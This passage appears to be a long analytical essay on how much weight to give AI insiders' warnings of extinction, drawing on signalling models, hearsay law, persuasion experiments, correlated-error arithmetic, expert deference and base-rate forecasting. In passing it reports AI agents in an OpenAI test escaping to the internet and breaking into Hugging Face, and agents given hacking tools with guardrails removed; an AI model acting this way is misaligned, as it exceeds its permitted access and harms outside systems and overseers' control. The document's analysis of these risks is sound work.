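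Economists usually study either statements that carry no penalty if false or disclosures that the audience can verify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum, and a company can move a warning along it by repeating it in a different place. A post on X carries little risk. A share prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits from investors, which is why State of AI expected Anthropic's candour to become costly there. But investors can also sue over a risk that the company left out. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of, so an alarming sentence in a prospectus may show only that they were thorough.

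### The same warning with two different prices

A small example shows how much depends on the hidden premise. A company earns $100 million if it says nothing about danger. Managers who believe the product is dangerous would value having warned the public at $30 million, because they want someone to deal with the danger. Managers who don't believe it care only about sales. The table shows what each kind of manager would get from a warning, in millions of dollars, compared with 100 for silence.

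| What a warning does to sales | Managers who believe in the danger | Managers who do not | What a listener learns from a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 20 | 110, so they warn | 80, so they keep quiet | The managers believe it |
| Gains 20 | 150, so they warn | 120, so they warn | Nothing |
| Loses 40 | 90, so they keep quiet | 60, so they keep quiet | Nobody warns |

The warning could be worded identically whatever it costs the managers. An observer can infer their belief from it only if it costs them something, but less than the $30 million that believers would pay. If it costs more than that, even believers keep quiet, and anyone who expects honest companies to speak up will wrongly take their silence as a sign of safety.

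A listener often won't know whether a warning gains or loses sales. Suppose the listener thinks the two are equally likely. Managers who believe the warning would issue it in either case, while managers who don't would issue it only if it gained sales, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The warning is then modest evidence that the managers believe what they say, though not that they are right.

### Why courts admit statements against interest

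American courts have long dealt with this kind of evidence. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. They do so because the speaker was not under oath, the jury could not watch the speaker's manner, and the other side could not cross-examine.

One exception, in Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is that a judge may admit a statement against interest, meaning one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A report from the New Jersey Courts quotes the drafting committee's reasoning that people don't say damaging things about themselves without good reason to think them true.

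The courts also set limits, several of which carry over to AI companies. *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019) explains that a defendant who wants to use someone else's confession must show that the speaker is unavailable to testify, that the statement exposed the speaker to criminal liability, and that other circumstances clearly support it. The exception substitutes for questioning the speaker in person. Amodei and Altman are available, so legislators who doubt their warnings can call them to a hearing and ask for the evidence.

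In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges must test each remark in a confession separately. Police had stopped a man with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car, and he told an investigator that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. Admitting that he was carrying the drugs hurt him, but naming Williamson as the owner could have helped him by making his own part look smaller. The Court refused to treat the whole confession as reliable just because some of it was damaging. Similarly, Hubinger's admission in his post that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence hurts the company, but it does not make his remark that the company is trying its best more credible, because that remark does the company no harm.

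The credibility of an admission also depends on the speaker's situation. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, repeated the drafting committee's caution that a suspect in custody may confess and implicate someone else "to curry favor with the authorities". AI companies, though not in custody, often address governments that are deciding how to regulate them. A frank admission may win an official's trust, which could give the company a say in the rules.

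Even after a judge admits a statement, the jury may disbelieve it. The hearsay exception mainly addresses the risk that the speaker is lying, but the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration among the things a court must consider in any witness. Someone who confesses to carrying drugs is in a good position to know whether the confession is true, as is Hubinger on whether Anthropic has an alignment plan. But nobody has observed the next decade, so the legal reasoning supports his admission about the plan much better than it supports his 10% estimate.

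### Experiments on speakers who argue against their interest

Psychologists have tested whether audiences reason the way the courts do. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the law should be tougher on criminals or more lenient. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he asked for leniency, but when he asked for toughness he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate how people come to trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

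Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken investigated the reasons for this effect in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose largest company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

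The researchers varied what participants knew about a speaker. Some learned that he had worked with environmental groups, and others that he had worked with industry. Some learned that his audience was company workers, and others that it was environmentalists and people who depended on tourism. He was more persuasive when his speech went against his background or his audience.

When the speaker's environmental background explained his speech, participants thought he was sincere but distrusted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When a friendly audience explained it, they distrusted his sincerity because they thought he was saying what his listeners wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

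A warning that loses a company sales is good evidence against a reporting bias, but it doesn't rule out a knowledge bias. State of AI notes that Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously. An outsider could have predicted much of what these people say from their backgrounds, just as participants could with the lawyer.

The effect does not always appear as predicted. Wood lists exceptions, including a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, who found that a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but persuaded the audience just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about.

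In these experiments, the researchers invented the speakers and measured whether readers changed their minds. They did not test whether people who argue against their own interest are right more often. The results explain why many people found Coxon and Hubinger convincing, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous. They also give a cynical company a motive to appear to harm itself, since doing so could win an audience's trust.

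### The aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster

Some people think the warnings justify caution even if nobody can be sure they are right. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make them safe.

Passengers would not need to trust this person much. Even if they thought the estimate had only a one in ten chance of being sound, and assumed no danger otherwise, the risk would still be 1%. Modern airliners have a fatal accident roughly once in several million flights, so no regulator would approve an aircraft with a 1% risk. The argument for caution about AI is similar. When a loss would be enormous and permanent, even a small chance of it can be reason enough to stop and check, provided that the harm from stopping is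 smaller than the danger it avoids.

The words "next generation" matter because, according to State of AI, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future ones that could improve themselves. The aircraft comparison is therefore an argument about whether to build those future models, and isn't a reason to stop using current ones.

Critics object that the two figures are of different kinds. Aircraft engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests and millions of past flights. Inside an AI company, as Axios explains, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. The critics are right about where the number comes from, but uncertainty doesn't make the technology safe. Few passengers would feel better if Boeing's safety chief explained that nobody had ever flown the new aircraft and that 10% was only a guess.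 For someone who must decide today whether to board, a guess of 10% counts as much as a measured 10%, as long as they accept the guess.

The difference between a guess and a measured rate matters more for deciding what to do next. A year of research could move a guess to 1% or to 50%, whereas a rate based on millions of flights would hardly change. People therefore have more reason to make time for research when the number is a guess, which is roughly what Amodei has proposed, and more reason to ask for other opinions. A passenger who hears 10% from one engineer and almost zero from another should not simply adopt the more frightening number.

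The comparison also leaves out the downsides of staying on the ground. A passenger can take another flight, but a country that slows its AI development may wait longer for new medicines, and a rival may carry on without it.

A warning from Boeing that its aircraft might crash would clearly hurt Boeing, because no one buys an aircraft for that reason. Boeing's safety chief therefore has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and readers who compare an AI company's warning to one from him or her assume that the company has the same reason, which it may not.

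## The view that the speakers are sincere but mistaken

Several prominent critics of the September warnings accept that the people who issued them are honest. Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, wrote that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". These critics disagree about what the insiders got wrong.

### What the critics think insiders get wrong

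Karpf attributes the insiders' mistake to their social circle. He writes that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them "ideologues" and compares their place in Silicon Valley to that of Scientology in Hollywood. In his reply to Amodei's essay, Karpf did not extend the presumption of sincerity to Altman and Musk. His argument about the Rationalists concerns the people making the forecast and includes almost nothing about how AI works. It can give an observer reason to trust the insiders less, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

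The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith but showed no inside knowledge. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's hacking incident, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%. On the hacking incident, Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The engineers could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball is right that Coxon revealed no secret, but the incident is still evidence even though it was already public, and the engineers' inattention matters if safety depends on people like them paying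 attention.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes the boldest technical claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. A day earlier, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the insiders are really describing AI agents. An agent is an ordinary program that sends its goal and current situation to a language model, carries out whatever the model suggests, records the result and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use such agents without serious trouble, but the agents behind the summer's attacks also had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, few limits on their actions and sometimes days to run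 unsupervised.

Newport thinks the companies could stop building this narrow type of agent and lose almost no revenue. He guesses that they carry on because they see it as their best route to superintelligence. He thinks the insiders' belief is false and dangerous, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

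Newport also dismisses recursive self-improvement as a futurist idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without technical detail. Evidence from the following two months makes this dismissal hard to defend. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) cites a November assessment by METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. In the same month, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Superintelligence may still be far off, but language models are less limited than Newport implied.

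The failure of language models would not settle the matter either. In a comment on Newport's earlier post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models said those doubts were no reason to stop discussing superintelligence. Another reader expected AI researchers to look for a different method.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think insiders overlook the work that must follow an invention. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies must turn a new method into products, and then people must change how they work to use them. Electricity took decades to make factories more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades too, with people and organisations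 keeping control throughout. They considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

Within months, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" did not mean trivial, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their later work gives more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and his coauthors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

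They criticize many AI chief executives for technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence would sweep aside every obstacle to transforming society. Even if AI quickly discovered a drug, clinical trials could still take years. This argument is stronger against the companies' promises than against their warnings, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval, as a new drug does. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

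### Where a shared mistake could come from

Thousands of capable people can make the same mistake if something pushes them all in one direction. For example, the companies may attract people who already believe superintelligence is near. If 100 of 1,000 AI researchers expect superintelligence soon, and 50 of them join a leading company along with 30 of the other 900, then 50 of the company's 80 researchers, or about 63%, expect it soon, compared with 10% of the whole field. This difference would arise even if nobody learned anything or changed their mind by joining.

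Alexander cited the company leaders' early warnings as evidence against a sales plot, and they also support the selection explanation. If these leaders believed in the danger before they had companies, they did not discover it by studying their own products. Marks's remark that senior staff are generally more concerned is similarly ambiguous. Senior employees see more of the company's private work, but many of them probably also joined early, when there were few reasons to join except a belief in superintelligence.

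Selection can also remove the most frightened people. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute concerned with superintelligence, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone convinced by that title would be unlikely to take a job building superintelligence. The companies therefore tend to employ people who expect superintelligence and think it acceptable to work on it. That should make their employees more worried than the average engineer but less worried than Yudkowsky.

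People in one intellectual community could come to share a mistake even without selection. Newport traced the history of this community, the Rationalists, in an essay for The New York Times, which Ara published in translation as *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026). Yudkowsky wrote the Rationalists' founding texts between 2006 and 2009, and their central idea was that uncontrolled superintelligence was the gravest threat to humanity. He also introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the company's first major investor. Brockman reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's work. Newport concedes that Altman and Amodei probably wouldn't call themselves Rationalists now, but he thinks their ties to the movement made a radical idea seem normal to them.

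People in such a group hear the same arguments from friends they respect, and a doubter may start to wonder what they have missed. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes conferences where believers make doubt feel like a lack of imagination, up-to-date knowledge or even empathy. The author met well-meaning experts there.

For comparison, Newport points to people with few links to the Rationalists. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that science-fiction talk about AI helps nobody, and Newport also cites a columnist's view that China treats AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell. But Huang's company supplies the chips, which gives him other reasons for calm. Hinton and Bengio also count against the theory, because both are alarmed and both were leading researchers long before the Rationalist movement existed.

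People who work on a technology every day can also overestimate its importance. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes how even some researchers credit AI systems with understanding or general reasoning that nobody has demonstrated, sometimes because of flawed tests or poor data. Narayanan and Kapoor see a related problem with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but an exam rewards memorising the law, while much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work, so people who watch benchmark scores all day overestimate what AI will do outside the tests.

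Vanity may also contribute to the mistake. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand, and that the men now seem to believe it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) presumes that safety researchers are sincere but suspects that they also get some pleasure from imagining themselves battling an evil machine army. Daily work could have the opposite effect, since an engineer who spends the week fixing a model's stupid errors might well find talk of superintelligence absurd.

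Lastly, building models and forecasting their effects on a society are different skills. Ball complains that the American senator Bernie Sanders presented Hinton, a Nobel laureate, as an expert worth heeding, although Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness make cognitive scientists despair. Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, has dismayed people who develop drugs by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

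A forecast of extinction draws on several kinds of knowledge. Hubinger is well placed to judge whether researchers can control the next generation of models. To judge whether an uncontrolled model would kill everyone, he also has to estimate how well governments, armies and power companies would respond, and he has no obvious advantage there, though very few people do. A specialist in disaster response who knows nothing about AI would have trouble judging whether the models can be controlled.

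### How many opinions a hundred insiders are worth

An observer should give less weight to the number of people who agree when those people share a source of error. If 100 people all learned a conclusion from the same essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

Suppose the error in each speaker's estimate has two parts, one that all the speakers share because they rely on the same arguments and one that is personal. Variance, the average of the squared errors, measures how large the errors typically are. Suppose each speaker's variance is 100, with 50 from the shared part and 50 from the personal part.

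When an observer averages 100 speakers' estimates, the personal errors largely cancel, since some estimates are too high and others too low. Their contribution to the variance falls from 50 to 50/100, or 0.5. The shared error, which has a variance of 50, doesn't cancel, so the average has a variance of 50.5. Two speakers with no shared error would do about as well, because the variance of their average would be 100/2, or 50.

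The shared fraction of the variance, here 0.5, is the correlation between any two speakers' errors. If it is *r*, then *n* speakers are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 10 speakers are worth | 100 speakers are worth | 1,000 speakers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

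A group whose members' errors have a correlation of *r* never counts for more than 1/*r* independent opinions, however large it is. The more than 1,100 employees who signed July's letter about pacing would count for about two at a correlation of 0.5, and about ten at 0.1. One outsider whose errors were the same size but unrelated to theirs would add a whole opinion, half as much as all the employees together at a correlation of 0.5.

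The formula holds only if the speakers are all equally accurate, each pair's errors are equally correlated and the observer takes a plain average. It also assumes that the shared error is equally likely to raise or lower the estimates. If a company hires only people who are already worried, their average estimate will tend to be too high, and neither a larger group nor this formula will correct that.

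Nobody knows how correlated AI insiders' errors are, because measuring that would require comparing their estimates with the truth about extinction, which isn't available. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high, because people also agree when they are all right, as a hundred people reading the same working thermometer would.

### What insiders have seen

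Insiders can reply that they know things outsiders don't, because they work with models months before the public sees them. Anthropic's staff knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security before outsiders confirmed most of it. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, thinks people who built a technology that works in countless fields "should not be completely dismissed".

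Better information makes each insider's opinion worth more. Suppose that access to unreleased models halves the typical size of an insider's errors. The variance then falls to a quarter, so one insider is worth four independent outsiders, and 100 insiders with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors are worth about eight. But private evidence can also raise the correlation, because a misleading internal test will mislead everyone who relies on it. And an employee who sees a model early learns what it can do now, which is only a small part of what Hubinger needs for a ten-year forecast.

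The selection explanation has a weakness too, because people may take a job in response to evidence of danger. Virologists who see early signs of an epidemic may join a vaccine company. A survey would then find far more alarm among its staff than in the general population, and the alarm would be justified. Some AI researchers may likewise have looked at how fast AI was improving, concluded that it was dangerous and taken jobs making it safe. The number of worried employees would then reflect the strength of the evidence. But if that evidence was public before they were hired, outsiders can examine it directly.

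Records of what employees believed when they were hired would help separate these cases. If their concern rose sharply after they gained access to unreleased models, including among those who were doubtful when hired, selection could not explain the change.

### The sceptics' own communities

Anyone who discounts insiders for sharing friends and incentives should apply the same scrutiny to the sceptics. Karpf and Newport reach similar conclusions partly because they use the same material. Both draw on the science journalist Adam Becker's account of Silicon Valley's beliefs, and Karpf cites Newport's essay to support his claim that Rationalism is essentially a cult. By the formula's logic, they count as fewer than two independent critics.

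Sceptics also have social reasons for their views. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore it at once. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, the philosopher May thinks many intellectuals feel that cheap machine intelligence threatens their income and status. He thinks they therefore accept any argument against AI they can find, and other writers get attention by supplying more.

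Groups with a financial interest in AI have also helped spread the backlash. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X for his study of it and sorted them into nine lines of attack, one of which was to call effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, a "doomer cult". Posts of all nine kinds surged after Coxon resigned. The accounts promoting them included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups tied to the industry, though some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to it. How often people hear the word "cult" is therefore poor evidence that it fits, though none of this suggests that anyone paid Karpf or Newport.

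The sceptics are also harder to count, because people who think AI is unimportant seldom write essays about it. As a result, many of the calmest opinions are missing from public debate.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Karpf could be right about every social pressure on Anthropic's staff, and AI could still be as dangerous as they think. Similarly, a child may believe that smoking causes cancer only because her parents are doctors, but her belief is still true.

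Both sides seem to accept this in principle. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the case for catastrophe, denied Alexander's charge that he had made personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) still called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable but agreed to answer his reasons.

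Explaining why people hold a belief reduces its value as evidence. But even if the explanation brings the likelihood ratio of a warning down to 1, someone who thought the risk was 5% before hearing the warning should still think it is 5%. To go lower, they would need a reason to think AI itself is less dangerous, such as Newport's doubts about language models or the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

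## Whether a non-specialist should defer, use base rates or judge the arguments

A reader trying to decide whether Newport is right about language models knows far less computer science than either Newport or Hubinger. The reader can defer to the people best placed to know, look up how often similar predictions came true, or study the arguments and judge them. Each approach has serious defenders but can go badly wrong.

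### Deferring to people who know more

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who went on to research catastrophic biological risks, argues for deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Epistemic modesty is the view that one's own reasoning deserves little more weight than that of any equally informed person. Lewis argues that people should nearly always base their estimates on the balance of opinion among their epistemic peers, who are as well placed as they are to answer the question, and their superiors, who are better placed, counting their own opinion as that of one more peer.

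Lewis imagines two equally competent people, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. After they have exchanged all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because neither has grounds to think the other made the mistake.

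Suppose they disagree in this way about 10,000 trees, and 60% prove to be oaks. Forecasters often score such estimates by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0, so lower scores are better. Adam would score 0.28 by staying at 0.8, Beatrice would score the same by staying at 0.4, and the bystander would score 0.24. Adam might object that adopting the bystander's estimate ignores the leaf shapes that convinced him. Lewis answers that Adam's 80% already reflects the leaves, so adjusting for them again would count them twice.

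Lewis advises people to find the group best qualified to answer a question and accept its answer if its members agree. If they disagree, nobody should be very confident in any answer. He warns against arguments that seem to settle a matter at once. A student in an introductory economics class learns an argument that a minimum wage must put people out of work, then discovers that economists are divided about it. The economists presumably know the argument, so they must also know something else. A reader who dismisses extinction warnings because people could unplug a dangerous machine is in the student's position, since safety researchers have discussed that reply for many years.

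Lewis also asks anyone who discounts Anthropic's staff because they share friends and read the same things, "How are you better?" Finding a bias in experts is a reason to trust them less, but they still know more about the subject, and the critic may be just as biased.

Deferring to experts is difficult when they disagree, because the observer must decide who counts as an expert. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether anyone would build a vastly more powerful explosive. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. With AI, a reader could defer to alignment researchers, machine-learning researchers in general or professional forecasters, and the answer may depend on that choice. Alignment researchers have studied the problem most, but many of them entered the field because they were already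 worried about the danger. Lewis admits that deciding which group to trust begins to resemble judging the question oneself.

Disagreement among experts doesn't justify calm. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, an observer who gives them equal weight ends up at about 5%.

Another objection to strong modesty is that few epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, accept it, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis concedes that he has no complete answer and exempts the principle from its own requirement to defer.

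### Choosing between rival experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other.

| Kind of evidence | How it applies to AI warnings |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | A listener can notice whether critics answer the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, or only criticise the people who make it. |
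| Agreement from other experts | The 1,100 employees who signed July's open letter count for more if they reached their views separately. |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Hinton's Nobel Prize shows that scientists respect his research, but he did not win it for forecasting. |
| Interests and biases | Anthropic's staff may profit from its shares, and investors who call the warnings absurd may profit from having no rules. |
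| Past record | Amodei's worry about a botnet within six to twelve months will be easier to judge by late 2027, whereas nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction after it comes true. |

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe the first knows more. A quick, smooth reply is much weaker evidence, since experts can be coached to give one. In public exchanges about AI, novices often can't even compare how well each side answers objections. For example, Karpf's criticism of the insiders is mostly about their social circle, so a reader can't learn much from it about who would win an argument over alignment.

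Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show when an extra supporter adds no evidence. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of calling AI dangerous if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 2. A follower repeats the expert's warning 90% of the time, whether or not the expert is right. The probability of hearing the warning from both is then 72% if the danger is real and 36% if it isn't, so the ratio is still 2. The follower's agreement would add evidence only if the follower were more likely to repeat the expert's correct warnings than the mistaken ones.

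To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. If AI companies also favour their own products, their warnings are too mild, but people who call the warnings promotion think the companies exaggerate the danger. A novice who knows only that a bias exists doesn't know which way to correct for it.

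A bias that affects a whole field is harder to spot, because the other experts a novice would ask for a second opinion share it. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates its findings to win funding. AI safety researchers could face this charge, since many of their donors fear a catastrophe.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such dates right shows their expertise to people who can't do the calculation. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so a novice has to rely on shorter-range predictions about what AI models will do.

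### The research behind base rates

People who prefer base rates can point to decades of research. The story of the Israeli curriculum adds little to it, since Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) makes a more general case. It draws on psychological research to argue that decision-makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they start from their own plans.

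Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, looked for the same fault in public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The forecasts had not improved over the 70 years the data covered. Rail lines attracted only about half the passengers planners expected.

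In his remedy, reference-class forecasting, a planner chooses a set of past projects large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. If half of past rail lines overran their budgets by 40% or more, for example, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 40% to the cost estimate.

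Flyvbjerg blames the bad forecasts on honest optimism and on deliberate lies told to win approval. His method can correct for both because it doesn't use what planners say about their own project. That would be very useful with AI companies, since an observer would not have to decide whether they were sincere.

The British government required the method for major projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the change. Other reforms may explain some of the fall, but projects in the United States, where the method was not widely used, fell short of their target for finishing within budget.

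*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found that the method generally gave good results, provided that the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A broad class such as "roads" includes many cases that differ widely, while a narrow class may include too few to trust. Some researchers reduced their errors by combining the base rate with details of the project. The review also describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some good ones.

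The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested predictions about politics and economics. His first large study ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, many experts did worse than chance, and simple rules such as extending a trend beat them all.

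From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of world events, generally between a month and a year ahead. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training covered several skills, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone. But when forecasters recorded which of the training's principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Better forecasters may have been more likely to use comparison classes.

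Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case. His results support this for events a few months away, whereas Hubinger's forecast covers ten years. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but become much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty.

Base rates are least useful when nothing similar has happened before. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes without historical precedent, and that unfamiliar technologies make it harder to choose a reference class. A run of safe cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 100 powerful technologies have appeared and none has wiped out humanity. If each had carried a 3% risk of doing so, the chance of surviving all of them would still have been about 5% (0.97^100). The record would therefore be overwhelming evidence against a typical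 risk of 10%, but only moderate evidence against 3%. It is also biased, because nobody would be left to count a technology that had killed everyone. And it applies to AI only if AI resembles the other technologies in the ways that make a technology dangerous, which is impossible to judge without some idea of how AI works.

### The dispute over the phrase "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Tetlock's evidence some years before he worked at OpenAI, asked people to stop using the phrase “outside view”. He opened with a claim he had once heard, that any attempt to understand an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities to superhuman levels) must rely on the outside view because nobody had ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since base rates would help far more if there had already been many takeoffs.

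As far as he could tell, "outside view" originally meant reference-class forecasting. Over two years he noticed people, including himself, using it for many other methods, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class.

| Method | What someone might say about AI warnings |
|---|---|
| Reference-class forecasting | "Two of the last 50 predictions like this came true." |
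| Deference to a large group | "Most computer scientists aren't worried." |
| Trend extrapolation | "AI has improved at a steady rate, so it will go on doing so." |
| Bias correction | "People in AI exaggerate, so I halve their figures." |
| Dislike of strange claims | "It sounds like science fiction." |
| Intuition about what is likely | "Human extinction just seems very improbable." |
| Mixing several methods | "I gave each of three methods a third of the weight." |

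Kokotajlo's main objection was that people use the reputation of reference-class forecasting to support other methods that are also called the outside view. Flyvbjerg measured the error in planners' forecasts, but someone who halves an insider's figure is guessing at the error. Tetlock's forecasters did not test a rule that strange claims are false. Some of the other methods are supported by evidence. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best individuals, and extrapolating simple trends gave better predictions than Tetlock's experts did. In 2019 Kokotajlo himself had treated the success of those extrapolations as strong evidence for the outside view.

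People use "inside view" just as loosely as "outside view". Kokotajlo had heard people describe deferring to a large group as an outside view and deferring to a few people they trusted as an inside view. His lists of what people call inside and outside views both include the same well-known model of AI progress.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defended the phrase in the comments. He uses it for reasoning that relies little on logical deduction or a causal model of the subject, and he thinks most of the methods fit that description. His example is a flyer claiming that the US government has found a way to treat cancer with entangled particles but politicians are hoarding them. Most people can reject this without knowing any quantum physics, because weird claims on flyers are almost always wrong. Garfinkel considers "weird claims on flyers" an ordinary reference class.

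Garfinkel also thought Tetlock's research was somewhat relevant to the other methods. It suggests that people predict complicated social events badly when they rely on their own theories, so an alternative doesn't have to be very good to be an improvement. If some people relied too heavily on outside views, he preferred to tell them so rather than ban the term "outside view". Kokotajlo replied that he liked most of the methods and only wanted to discuss each on its merits. Garfinkel agreed that someone who defends a particular forecast has to be more specific.

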